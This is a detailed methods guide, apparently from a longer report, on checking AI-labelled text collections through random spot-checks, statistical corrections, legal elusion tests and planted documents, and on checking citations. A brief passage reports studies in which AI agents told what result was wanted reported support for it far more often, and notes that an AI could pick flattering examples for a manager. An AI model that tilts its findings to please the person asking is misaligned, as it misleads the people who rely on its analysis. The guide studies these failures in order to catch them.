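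In the demonstration, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper from a research brief. It generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them through sub-agents, helpers it started for particular tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 also labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. All five labels agreed for about 82% of them. Only two outputs got the label "Hypothesising". The agent may have rarely formed hypotheses, or the rule of one label per output may have hidden hypotheses that came up during other work. A reviewer can check by following the links and reading the outputs.

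Pilditch and colleagues stress that labels can be stable without being valid. If a model misreads a rule the same way five times, its labels will agree perfectly, and only a comparison with something independent, such as labels that people made separately, would expose the mistake. Labels can also look stable just because the software saves earlier answers and returns them when the user repeats a request. Transect also lets users replace the category names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions. If the labels then change a lot, the model may have been relying on the names.

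### How much the analyst can choose

Pilditch and colleagues also warn that AI labelling gives the analyst a lot of freedom. The analyst chooses the model, the definitions, the statistics, and whether to label single actions or long stretches of work. Even if each choice is defensible, the analyst can reach a result that nobody else would reproduce. Statisticians call this problem the "garden of forking paths".

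*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from published social science. It compared the conclusions drawn from AI labels with those drawn from human labels about whether groups of texts differed, for example whether one party's manifestos were more right-wing than another's. The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, though these models are old now and the figure may not hold for current ones. Where the human labels showed no difference, someone free to pick among the models and prompts could produce one in 94% of cases. Wrong conclusions were most common where the evidence for a difference was borderline. A larger corpus reduces the effect of chance, but not of errors that a model makes consistently.

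The wording of the request also affects the result. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that a hypothesis was implausible and pressed others to search for results that supported it. Across three data sets, the share of runs that reported support differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these extremes, and the difference remained among runs that passed the AI's check. A manager who asks the AI to show that the app caused the rise is therefore more likely to hear that it did.

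Getting opinions from more AIs doesn't settle which choice is right. When Gao and Xiao's agents revised their work after getting written reviews from other AIs, their estimates stayed about as far apart as before. The estimates converged only after the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because the agents imitated those reports.

Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the choices in advance and reporting every combination of model and prompt tried. To follow this, the company would write down the codebook, the prompt, the model and how it will treat ambiguous complaints before the full run, then log any later change and the reason for it. If two definitions are reasonable, it can report both totals, such as 12% with disputed refunds and 10% without.

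### What to publish

IRE's August 2026 article says newsrooms that use AI labels should publish the underlying data, the model, the definition of what it was used to find, the number of items that people checked, and the accuracy they found. If the journalists then corrected some labels by hand, they should also give the accuracy of the figures in the story.

That is enough for a reader to judge whether the work was serious, but repeating it would require more. Pilditch and colleagues' list includes the source documents, settings, stored results, any custom code, and the versions of the software and models. The newspaper in IRE's example named its model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but left out the full prompt because it was too long.

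IRE's five elements also don't include the number of prompts the journalists tried, although the article advises changing the prompt or the model until the accuracy is good enough. If ten prompts are each truly 91% accurate and make unrelated mistakes, the best of them would score about 93% on 400 posts by luck alone. Tai and Li avoid this by keeping separate documents for the final test, and a newsroom can do the same by checking its chosen prompt on a fresh random sample.

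## Spot-checking labels and correcting the totals

Once the AI has saved a label for every complaint, people can find out how often the labels are wrong. They read a few hundred complaints, label them under the same codebook and compare their labels with the AI's. If a program picked those complaints at random, the comparison also shows how far to adjust the 12%.

### Drawing the sample

The program should draw from the full list of 200,000 identifiers, leaving out the pilot complaints, so that every other complaint has the same chance of selection. Taking the first 500 in the file could skew the sample, because the file may be sorted by date or product. The draw has to include complaints that the AI marked "no", since any billing errors it missed are among them.

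Checking examples that the AI chose is a much weaker test than checking a random sample. Suppose a third of the 24,000 flagged complaints don't concern billing errors. The AI could supply 20 clear examples from the 16,000 that do, and a manager who read them would find no mistakes. If a program had picked 20 flagged complaints at random, the chance of finding no mistakes would be about 1 in 3,000.

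At a minute each, 500 complaints take one person a little over eight hours.

### Keeping the AI's answers out of sight

The people who label the sample should see only the complaint and the codebook. The company has to hide the AI's label and the quotation and reason saved with it, because a quotation such as "you took the March payment twice" reveals which label the AI chose.

People asked to correct an AI's labels may leave wrong ones in place, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts sorted the paragraphs of interview transcripts into 20 topics. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another while seeing GPT-4's labels. Agreement between the experts and GPT-4 averaged 0.44 when they worked unaided and 0.72 when they could see its labels (0 is chance,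 1 is perfect). GPT-4's measured precision rose from 44% to 71% and its recall from 58% to almost 80%, although its labels were the same. The experts also worked more than twice as fast when they could see the labels.

Four experts and four transcripts are not many, but a larger experiment had a similar result. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 people online to label excerpts from community conversations, mainly about vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. In the New York excerpts, the overlap with GPT-4's labels was 40% when people worked unaided and between 81% and 87% when they saw its suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the conversations. Unaided, people found 4 excerpts in which someone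 based a vaccination decision on data, but with suggestions they found 19. These people felt more confident with suggestions but did not work faster.

Neither experiment proves that people who saw the suggestions labelled worse, and a suggestion can point out something a reader missed. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled texts by what they reveal about the speaker, a model recognised "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, which the human annotators had overlooked. But a check needs an independent second opinion, and even good suggestions remove that independence. The project therefore showed people the model's labels only after they had recorded their own.

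If a reviewer rereads only the complaints on which the person and the AI disagreed, any change to the person's yes-or-no label makes it match the AI's, and mistakes that both made go unnoticed. The review is fairer if it also includes some complaints on which they agreed and the reviewer isn't told which labels came from the person and which from the AI.

### How far people agree with each other

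Two people should label all 500 complaints separately. Suppose each says "yes" to 45, and they agree on 36 of those. They agree on 482 of the 500 labels, or 96.4%, but most of that agreement is easy to reach because both say "no" to most complaints. Two people who each picked 45 complaints at random would agree on about 83.6% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, the scale that Choi and colleagues used, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the pair achieved. Here it is (96.4 − 83.6) / (100 − 83.6), or 0.78.

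The two people then discuss the 18 complaints they disagree on, still without seeing the AI's labels, and agree that 45 complaints in the sample concern billing errors. Their decisions on the 18 matter a good deal, since counting them all as "yes" would have given 10.8% of the sample and counting them all as "no" would have given 7.2%. The company should report that range as well as the confidence interval, which covers only random sampling error.

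Agreement between people is a useful benchmark for the AI, since nobody should expect the AI to match one person better than another person would. But it is a poor guide to whether the AI's totals are right. In the invented example, each person says "yes" to nine complaints that the other rejects, so their totals are the same. An AI with a similar agreement score might make nearly all its mistakes in one direction, which would make its total too high or too low.

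### Correcting the 12%

Suppose that the sample gives these results:

| | People said yes | People said no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI said yes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| AI said no | 5 | 435 | 440 |
| Total | 45 | 455 | 500 |

The AI and the people agree on 475 of the 500 labels, or 95%. Kappa is 0.73, not far below the 0.78 between the two people. Yet the AI flagged 60 complaints and the people found only 45, so the AI's total is a third too high. Its precision is 67% (40 of 60) and its recall is 89% (40 of 45). These figures replace the 90% and 80% used as an illustration earlier. The recall figure is rough because it depends on only 45 complaints, and its 95% interval runs from about 77% to 95%.

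The correction is the average of the human label minus the AI's label across all the complaints in the sample, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The difference is −1 for the 20 complaints that only the AI flagged, +1 for the 5 that only people flagged, and 0 for the rest, so the average is (5 − 20) / 500, or −3 percentage points. The AI flagged 12% of the whole corpus, and adding the correction brings that share to 9%.

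The width of the interval depends on how much these differences vary. Their variance is 25/500 − 0.03², or 0.0491. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.99 points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 1.9 points. The 95% interval is about 7.1% to 10.9%, which excludes the 12% that the AI reported.

The human labels alone also give 9%, but with a wider interval, from about 6.5% to 11.5%. To make that interval as narrow as the corrected one, people would have to read about 830 complaints instead of 500.

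The AI's labels help because they show whether the sample was typical. Here the AI flagged 12% of both the sample and the corpus, so the two methods give the same estimate. Suppose the sample had happened to include more billing complaints, so that people found 50 and the AI flagged 66. The human labels alone would then give 10%. The correction would be (50 − 66) / 500, or −3.2 points, which lowers the AI's 12% to 8.8%. The corrected estimate is lower than 10% because it accounts for the AI flagging more of the sample (13.2%) than of the corpus (12%).

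The correction applies only to the total. About a third of the 24,000 flagged complaints are still wrongly flagged, and nobody knows which ones, so the company should not send them all to the refunds team without checking them further. A sample of 500 is also little use for very rare complaints. For those, the company needs to search the complaints that the AI did not flag.

### Prediction-powered inference

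This method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for many kinds of estimate, including medians and regressions. For averages, it is the same as what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. Let N be the number of documents that only the AI labelled, n the number that people also labelled, f the AI's label and Y the human label. Then:

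estimate = (average of f over the N documents) − (average of f − Y over the n documents)

95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √( variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N )

With almost 200,000 AI labels, the second term under the square root is too small to matter.

The method assumes nothing about the AI's accuracy. If the AI labelled complaints at random, the corrected figure would still be right on average, though with a wide interval. The method does assume that the human labels are correct and that the sample and the rest of the corpus come from the same source, which a random draw ensures. The interval is approximate and works badly when the sample contains very few disagreements between the AI and human labels.

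*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the AI's labels must also not depend on the human labels in the sample. So if the company rewrites the prompt to fix the 25 disagreements, it needs a new human-labeled sample.

If the AI labels poorly, the corrected interval can be wider than the one from the human labels alone. In the example, the correction narrows the interval because the variance of the differences (0.049) is smaller than the variance of the human labels (0.082). If the AI and the people had disagreed on about 50 complaints instead of 25, the correction would have widened it. *PPI++* (2023) presents a version that gives the AI's labels less weight when they are less informative. In the example, the best weight is about two thirds, which gives a narrower interval of about 7.3% to 10.7%.

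The same formula shows how many complaints people need to read. If the error rates stay the same, the numbers are roughly:

| Margin of error | Human labels alone | Human labels plus the basic correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 790 | 470 |
| 1 point | 3,150 | 1,890 |
| Half a point | 12,600 | 7,500 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives similar formulas for planning studies, and warns that researchers who treat AI labels as human labels will plan samples that are too small.

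*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests that experts should typically label 5–10% of the corpus. For the company, that would be 10,000 to 20,000 complaints, far more than it needs. The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus, unless the sample is a large part of the corpus. The 500 labels would give about the same margin for two million complaints as for 200,000.

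### Design-based supervised learning

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduces a closely related method for social scientists, who often want to know how a label varies with several things at once. For example, the company might ask how billing complaints vary with product, region and month.

Their method, design-based supervised learning, starts by using the human labels to predict what a person would say about each complaint. In the example, a complaint that the AI flagged gets a value of 0.67, because people said "yes" to 40 of 60 such complaints. One that it did not flag gets 0.011. The method then corrects the values of the complaints that people read, using this formula:

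corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) / (chance of selection)

Each complaint had a 1 in 400 chance of selection, so each one that people read stands for 400. If the AI flagged a complaint and a person said "no", its corrected value is 0.67 + 400 × (0 − 0.67), or about −266, where 0.67 is the predicted value for that complaint. The result is meaningless for a single complaint, but the corrected values average 9% over all 200,000. The researcher can then use them in a regression. The method splits the sample into parts and predicts the values in each part from the labels in the others, so that no prediction is checked against the labels that produced it.

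Some complaints can have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as every chance is known and none is zero. For example, the company could draw 250 of the flagged complaints and 250 of the unflagged ones. With the same error rates, the margin would fall from 1.9 points to about 1.4, but that estimate would depend on finding about three missed complaints in the unflagged group.

Totals need correcting even when the labels are highly accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated how common various categories were in real collections of about 500 texts, using an older model's labels and 100 human labels. For misinformation, the model was 78% accurate, but its uncorrected estimate was off by 9 percentage points. The corrected estimates had almost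 no bias, and their typical error was 4.3 points, against 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a task where the model was only 61% accurate, the corrected estimates were barely better than those from the human labels alone, with a typical error of 4.9 points against 5.0.

Like prediction-powered inference, the method depends on good human labels. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) covers the case where those labels also contain errors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software packages that researchers can use to make the corrections, including dsl for the statistics language R.

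### How a steady share can look like a rise

The AI reported that billing complaints rose from 8% to 12%. That can happen even if the true share was 9% in both years.

Suppose 9% of complaints are about billing in both years, and the AI finds 40 of every 45 of them. It then correctly flags 9% × 40/45 = 8% of all complaints each year. Last year it flagged none of the other 91%, so it reported 8%. This year it wrongly flags 20 of every 455 of these other complaints, which adds 91% × 20/455 = 4%, so it reports 12%.

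The new app could easily cause this. When its payment screen crashes, customers write that their "payment failed", and the AI mislabels some of these complaints as billing errors. That screen did not exist last year. Labelling both years with the same model and prompt would not help, because the complaints themselves have changed.

Each year therefore needs its own random sample. If people read 500 complaints from last year, they might find 45 billing errors, of which the AI flagged 40, with no false alarms. Last year's figure then rises by 1 point to 9%, the same as this year's corrected figure. The margin of error on the change is about 2.1 points, so the samples rule out a four-point rise but not a rise of one or two points. Applying this year's 3-point correction to both years would change 8% and 12% to 5% and 9%, which still shows the false four-point rise.

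The same thing can happen in any comparison between groups, such as app users and other customers, or two regions. If the AI makes different errors in the two groups, those errors can create an apparent difference or hide a real one.

### Tests on published social science

Baumann and colleagues counted mistakes of this kind by comparing conclusions from AI labels with conclusions from human ones. They call it "LLM hacking" when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not anyone intended it. They split the texts for each task into pairs of groups, for example by the author's sex or by whether a text contained a certain word, giving 2,361 comparisons. They counted a difference as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

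GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels showed a difference, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. Even when GPT-4o got the direction right, its estimate of the size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

Accurate labels gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The error rate was also not significantly related to agreement between people, so a company can't assume that a question is safe to give to an AI just because its staff all answer it the same way.

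The rates probably overstate the danger for the company. Many of the collections had only a few hundred or a few thousand texts, so small errors could change whether a result was statistically significant. The set-up also limited the models to 20-token answers, which left no room to reason in writing. But better models can still make different errors in different groups, and only human labels from each group would show those differences.

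Baumann and colleagues also tested remedies, and their results are less favourable to statistical corrections than those of Egami and colleagues. Researchers who mixed human and AI labels without any correction would have found false differences 30% to 38% of the time. With 100 human labels and no AI, the rate was around 10%. The corrections also reduced false differences, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mix. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance between the two kinds of error.

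This is consistent with the arithmetic for the 12%. Correcting a biased estimate usually widens its interval, which makes small differences harder to detect. For a single total, the company can compare the corrected interval with the one from human labels alone. If the corrected interval is no narrower, the AI's labels haven't made the estimate more precise, and the company can report the estimate from human labels.

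### How two real projects checked their labels

Consult, the UK government tool that sorted the water-review responses, has been checked more than most such tools. The government's Incubator for AI both built and evaluated it. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as fillers. Six experts reviewed the responses with Consult's themes already ticked and changed any themes they thought were wrong. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of the responses, and Consult's F1 score was 0.76. They spent a median of 23 seconds on each response.

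The evaluation concludes that Consult ranked the themes almost as the experts did, and that the ranking matters more for policy than exact counts. On one question, though, the top two themes changed places, so an official asking for the most common concern would have received a different answer. Consult assigned theme A to 318 responses and theme B to 277, while the experts assigned them to 250 and 329. Consult also marked only 47 responses as "Other", the label for responses that fit none of the themes, compared with 793 for the experts.

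A much larger test followed, on a consultation about disability benefits. In Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. Two people separately reviewed each of 17,000 of the responses, and their F1 score against each other was 0.71. On the rest, Consult's F1 score against a single reviewer was 0.82. Incubator for AI takes this as a sign that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

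But all the reviewers started from Consult's themes, which favours Consult in two ways. Anchoring probably made them accept some themes they would not have chosen themselves. Even without anchoring, two reviewers who correct the same set of themes tend to differ more from each other than from the original. If each independently changes the themes on 20% of the responses, each will match Consult on 80%, but both will keep Consult's themes on only 64%, and they will match each other on few of the rest. The officials also gave further feedback on the themes between the two parts of the test, which may have raised the later score.

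The reviewers' changes are more informative than the scores. Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, a net gain of about 18 themes for every 100 responses, so Consult's counts were too low overall, even as judged by people who had seen its answers. The UK government describes Consult's scores on the water review as an increase from the 0.76 it scored on the Scottish consultation, but the two consultations had different questions and reviewers, so the increase may not be due to a better tool.

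In the second project, the AI company Imbue analysed public comments about making AI accountable, which had been sent to the NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy. Imbue's *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA’s AI RFC* describes how GPT-4 read 1,198 comments and answered 15 yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the author was worried about losing privacy. Imbue asked each question at least three times and kept the most common answer. To check GPT-4's answers, it paid 406 people who had not seen them to answer the same questions about 929 of the comments.

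Imbue measured accuracy on 18 comments that its staff had chosen for variety and carefully labelled. GPT-4 matched those labels slightly more often than the paid participants did. Both tended to report concerns that the commenters had not expressed. This would make many of the published percentages too high, but 18 hand-picked comments can't show by how much. Imbue had also rewritten the questions until people agreed about these comments, and had adjusted the prompt so that GPT-4 would label them correctly. Even if the 18 had been a fresh random sample and GPT-4 had made no mistakes on a question, its true error rate on that question could still have been as high as 15%.

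The 929 comments would have made a much better test. Imbue could have used them to correct each percentage, as in the billing example. But Imbue had left out comments over 2,000 characters to spare the participants, so the 929 were not a random sample of all the comments. The corrected percentages would have applied only to shorter comments, unless people also read some of the long ones.

Imbue spent about $4,000 on human labels and a similar amount on the models, and worried about what would have happened if 100,000 people had submitted comments. The cost of running the models would have grown with the number of comments, but the human sample could have stayed the same size.

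## Looking for what the AI missed

The random sample of 500 contained only five billing complaints that the AI had missed, too few to show what kind of complaint it overlooks. To find out what else is missing, the company should start with the files.

### Accounting for every file

An AI can't label a complaint that never reached it. Software may fail to open a damaged file, or may extract no words from a scanned letter.

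Lawyers have detailed rules for this problem, because each side in an American lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents the other side requests. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts set such rules for a class action in its *ESI Protocol Order* (2026), which covers electronically stored information (ESI). The parties must unpack compressed files completely, including archives inside other archives. If they can't process a document they should hand over, they replace it with a page that reads "File Could Not Be Processed". A party that uses search terms must explain how it will review material with too little searchable text, such as video and audio.

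The company can keep a similar account of its complaints. Suppose it received 206,000 files:

| Files | Number |
|---|---|
| Received | 206,000 |
| Exact duplicates, removed | 3,500 |
| Empty | 1,200 |
| Scanned letters with no readable text | 900 |
| Damaged or password-protected | 400 |
| Labelled by the AI | 200,000 |

The last five rows should add up to the first. Even if all 900 letters were about bills, the corrected share of billing errors would rise only from 9% to 9.4%. But a relative settling a dead customer's account may well send a letter, so someone should read the letters before the company states that no complaint mentions a death.

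Removing duplicates needs some care. Under the Massachusetts order, a party may remove exact copies but must agree with the other side before removing near-duplicates. Two customers who send the same form letter have each made a complaint, and the company should count both.

Files can also open but lose text, for example when software ignores an attachment or cuts off a long letter. To check, someone can compare 50 random originals with the text the model received, and look through the shortest texts in the corpus. Files missing from the original export won't appear in the account, so finding them requires a separate record, such as the customer service department's list of case numbers, or a sample of messages that people can trace to the transcripts that should contain them.

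### The elusion test

The AI flagged 24,000 complaints as billing errors, and about 16,000 of them were. It did not flag the other 176,000. Lawyers check unflagged items like these with an elusion test. They read a random sample to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of unflagged items that the AI should have flagged.

Suppose people read 1,000 of the unflagged complaints and find 11 about billing errors. The elusion rate is 1.1%, so the AI missed about 1,900 complaints in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 970 to 3,450. Recall is 16,000 / (16,000 + 1,900), or about 89%, with an interval of 82% to 94%. The sample of 500 gave a wider interval, from 77% to 95%.

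This calculation treats the 16,000 as exact, although it is an estimate from a sample of only 60 flagged complaints. That uncertainty has little effect on recall, which would be between 87% and 91% if precision were anywhere in the sample's interval of 53% to 78%. Counting all 24,000 flagged complaints as correct would be a larger error, raising the recall figure to 93%.

Recall can be low even when the elusion rate is low, so an elusion rate of 1.1% does not mean that recall is 98.9%. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues warn lawyers against this mistake in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*. In their example, an AI flags 100,000 of a million documents, 55% of them correctly, and 5% of the other 900,000 are relevant. The AI has found 55,000 relevant documents and missed 45,000, so its recall is only 55% although its elusion rate is 5%. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which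 sells document review software. Relativity reports a similar pattern from a test of its own AI product, aiR for Review. The product's elusion rate was only 2 percentage points lower than an older method's (1% against 3%), but its recall was 24 points higher (88% against 64%).

Recall and elusion rate differ most for rare subjects. If the AI flagged none of the 300 complaints about overheating batteries, its recall would be zero and its elusion rate 0.15%.

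Recall is also harder to measure for rare subjects. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them relevant. Reviewers read 1,500 documents that the AI had set aside as irrelevant and find 10 relevant ones. Estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. The interval should be even wider, because the figure of 10,000 is also an estimate from a sample.

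### Who reads the sample

The result depends on how carefully people read the sample. ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, warns in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* of bias when reviewers know that every document was originally judged irrelevant. They may expect to find nothing and read less carefully. The company can avoid this by mixing a few hundred flagged complaints into the 1,000 and hiding the AI's labels.

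Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend hiding the AI's labels from reviewers at first, but they then show reviewers the labels and have them reconsider every disagreement. Because this second look covers only disagreements, it can make the AI seem better but never worse. If the reviewers changed their minds about 3 of the 11, the estimate would fall from 1,900 missed complaints to 1,400. Ahmadia and colleagues advise keeping a log of such changes, which would let the company report both figures.

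People miss things too. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. If the company's readers missed a quarter of the billing errors in their sample, the sample really contained about 15 errors, and recall was nearer 86%.

The 11 missed complaints may be more useful than the rate. If seven of them are in Spanish, the company can improve the prompt, relabel every Spanish complaint and test the result on a fresh sample. Reading the missed complaints also shows how serious they are. Recall doesn't measure this, because missing a complaint about a small late fee lowers it as much as missing one from a customer who lost a month's wages. In *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, Cameron objected when the judge in a mock hearing accepted AI review based on recall and precision figures.

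### How lawyers validate AI review

In *James v. Cerebras*, authors accuse the AI company Cerebras of training language models on pirated books. In July 2026 the two sides agreed on rules for using AI to decide which documents to hand over. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists the main ones. A party that uses AI must disclose its prompts and name any types of document the AI did not read. It must also test a sample of the documents the AI excluded, and the sample must be large enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The parties expect an elusion rate (the share of excluded documents that are relevant) of no more than 3%. If it is higher, they must confer and take corrective measures (Kelly Twigger, *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*).

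Twigger points out that a margin of 2 points takes about six times as many documents as the more usual 5 points. The standard formula gives about 2,400 and 385. But that formula assumes the worst case, in which half of the excluded documents are relevant. If only 3% are, about 280 documents are enough for a margin of 2 points. A rule that sets a margin should therefore also state the number of documents to check.

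Twigger considers the 3% limit demanding, but that depends on how common the relevant documents are. In the company's case, an elusion rate of 3% would mean about 5,300 missed billing complaints and a recall of 75%. Twigger says lawyers have generally been able to defend a recall of 70% to 80%. For a rarer subject, with only 2,000 complaints correctly flagged, the same 3% would mean about 5,900 missed complaints and a recall of 25%.

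Lawyers often run a keyword search and give the AI only the documents that match. The elusion test can then overlook relevant documents that the search removed, because a sample of the documents the AI rejected doesn't include them. If the search keeps 80% of the relevant documents and the AI flags 89% of those, overall recall is 71%. The Cerebras rules therefore require a party to disclose that it is combining methods, and let the other side sample the documents those methods exclude.

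Without such an agreement, the other side may get much less. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow its files to 204,444 documents. Relativity aiR then made the final decisions on relevance, and people checked samples of the results. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) reports that the judge denied the plaintiffs' request for the elusion estimates because LinkedIn had disclosed everything the rules in that case required and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency. But an elusion estimate is one of the best ways to find a deficiency. The judge did order the two sides to discuss the search strings.

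Two days later, another ruling in the same federal district reached the opposite result. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, report that the court ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant. Those documents had been used to train an older kind of review software. Berman and colleagues expect courts to keep disagreeing where the parties have not agreed on rules.

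### Testing "no complaint mentions a death"

The elusion test works for billing errors because the AI missed a lot of them, but it is far too weak to support a claim that something is absent.

If a share p of complaints mention a death, a random sample of n complaints has a (1 − p)^n chance of containing none of them. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if people read 300 random complaints and find no deaths, they can be 95% confident only that the share is below about 1%. In a corpus of 200,000, up to about 2,000 complaints could still mention a death.

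Suppose 20 complaints mention a death. A random sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of containing at least one of them. For a 95% chance, people would have to read almost 28,000 complaints, which would take more than 450 hours at a minute each.

The company should therefore search for deaths directly, and in several ways, because each method has its own blind spots.

- A word search can cover "died", "funeral", "widow", "executor", "passed away" and "my late husband", along with common misspellings and the other languages that customers use. It will miss any wording that nobody thought of.
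- The AI can answer a separate question about every complaint: does it state or suggest that someone has died? Allowing the answer "possibly" gives people more to read but should catch more indirect references.
- Software can rank complaints by how close their meaning is to a few example sentences. It may rank a long complaint low if the death takes up only one line.
- The company's own records may list accounts that it closed because the customer had died. People can look up any complaints linked to those accounts, however the relatives worded them.

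People then read everything the searches find. They need a rule for what counts, because a widow who closes her late husband's account mentions a death but does not blame the company for it. If the managers want to know about deaths that a product may have caused, that question needs its own label.

If the searches find no deaths, the company should report that the searches found none, not that none exist. It should also list the search terms, the prompt and any files it could not search.

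### Planting complaints to test the search

The company can measure how well a search works by planting complaints in the corpus. Someone writes 50 complaints that mention a death in various ways, gives them ordinary identifiers and scatters them among the real complaints. If the search finds 46, its recall on the planted complaints is 92%, with a 95% interval of about 81% to 98%.

That would be much stronger evidence than a small random sample. If the search had an 8% chance of missing each real complaint, independently of the others, it would miss both of two real complaints less than 1% of the time. Even at 81% recall, the lower end of the interval, it would miss both less than 4% of the time.

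But real complaints may be harder to find than planted ones. People who make up a complaint about a death tend to state the death plainly and near the start, as in the needle tests that models do well on. A real customer may spend a page on a router and mention in passing that "Mum isn't here to use it any more". If the same person writes the prompt and the planted complaints, both will reflect the same guesses about what customers say. Real complaints may also resemble one another, so a search that misses one may miss them all.

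The company can make better plants from real text by taking complaints about deaths from earlier years and changing the names and dates. If it has none, someone who hasn't seen the prompt or the search terms can add a sentence about a death to ordinary complaints. The company should submit some of the plants as scanned letters and attachments, before the software opens any files, so that they test the whole process. It must keep a list of the plants and remove them before it counts or quotes anything.

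### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method, called capture-recapture, also works for documents.

Suppose two searches look for complaints that mention an injury. People check the results and confirm 60 genuine complaints from one search and 50 from the other, with 40 found by both. The second search found 40 of the first search's 60, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the injury complaints, there are 50 / (2/3), or 75, in total. The two searches together found 70 different complaints, so they missed about five. Chance alone could put the total anywhere from 70 to about 81.

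This estimate assumes that the second search is no more likely to find the complaints the first search found than the ones it missed. In practice it usually is more likely to, because both searches find the plainly worded complaints and miss the vague ones. Suppose 25 more customers wrote only that they "ended up in A&E", and neither search can recognise this as an injury. The true total is 100, but the estimate is still 75. The estimate is particularly likely to be too low when both searches use the same model with slightly different prompts.

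The estimate can also be too high. If one search covers mainly English complaints and the other mainly Spanish ones, they will find few of the same complaints even if each is thorough. The method works best when the searches use different approaches but cover the same files, such as a word search and a search of the company's injury claims. Because shared blind spots are so common, treating the result as a minimum is safer. If many complaints seem to remain, the company should keep looking, but an estimate that "about five" remain is weak evidence that the search is nearly complete.

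### What a summary leaves out

The AI may label a complaint correctly and still leave its subject out of the written report. Two tests from 2024 measured omissions like this in summaries of long texts. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues hired people who had already read 26 recent works of fiction to check AI summaries of them. The readers found false statements, omissions of important parts of the stories, and too much emphasis on the endings. For *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues generated sets of about 100 documents and repeated certain points across each set, so they knew what a full summary should contain. They scored each AI summary on how many of those points it covered and whether it cited the right documents. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus scored under 20% when given all the documents at once, compared with an estimated 56% for people.

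Those models are long out of date, but newer ones still leave things out, as the low completeness scores in Artificial Analysis' test on medical records showed. The parties in the Cerebras case required checks for "oversummarization", according to Twigger.

Every summary leaves something out, so the company should decide beforehand what its report must include. It might require every subject with more than 200 complaints, and every safety problem no matter how few customers raise it. A program can list the labels that meet this rule, and a person can tick off the ones the report covers.

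That works only for subjects that have a label. To look for subjects without one, people can draw 50 random complaints and check whether the report covers the main point of each. If it misses the main point of nine, it leaves out the main point of an estimated 18% of all complaints, with an interval of about 9% to 31%. Reading those nine will show whether they are unrelated or come from several customers with the same problem. But a sample of 50 has only about a 7% chance of including any of the 300 complaints about overheating batteries, so someone should also group and read the short descriptions that the AI saved with the "other" label.

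## Checking citations and quotations

Suppose the AI also writes the managers a longer report, with the five quotations and a complaint number after most sentences. People can check five things about each reference, from least work to most: whether the complaint exists, whether any quotation matches it, whether it supports the sentence, whether the rest of the complaint reverses the meaning, and whether the complaint is typical of the whole set. A program can check the first two for every reference in seconds. Someone has to read the complaint to check the next two, and the last needs a random sample.

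### Existence and exact wording

A program checks that each cited complaint exists by looking up its number in the company's list. A lookup can fail even when the citation is real. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations that AI agents gave in answers to open questions in biomedicine. Its first count of invented citations was more than ten times too high because databases had rejected some of the requests. After a second check, only 0.7% of the citations pointed to nothing.

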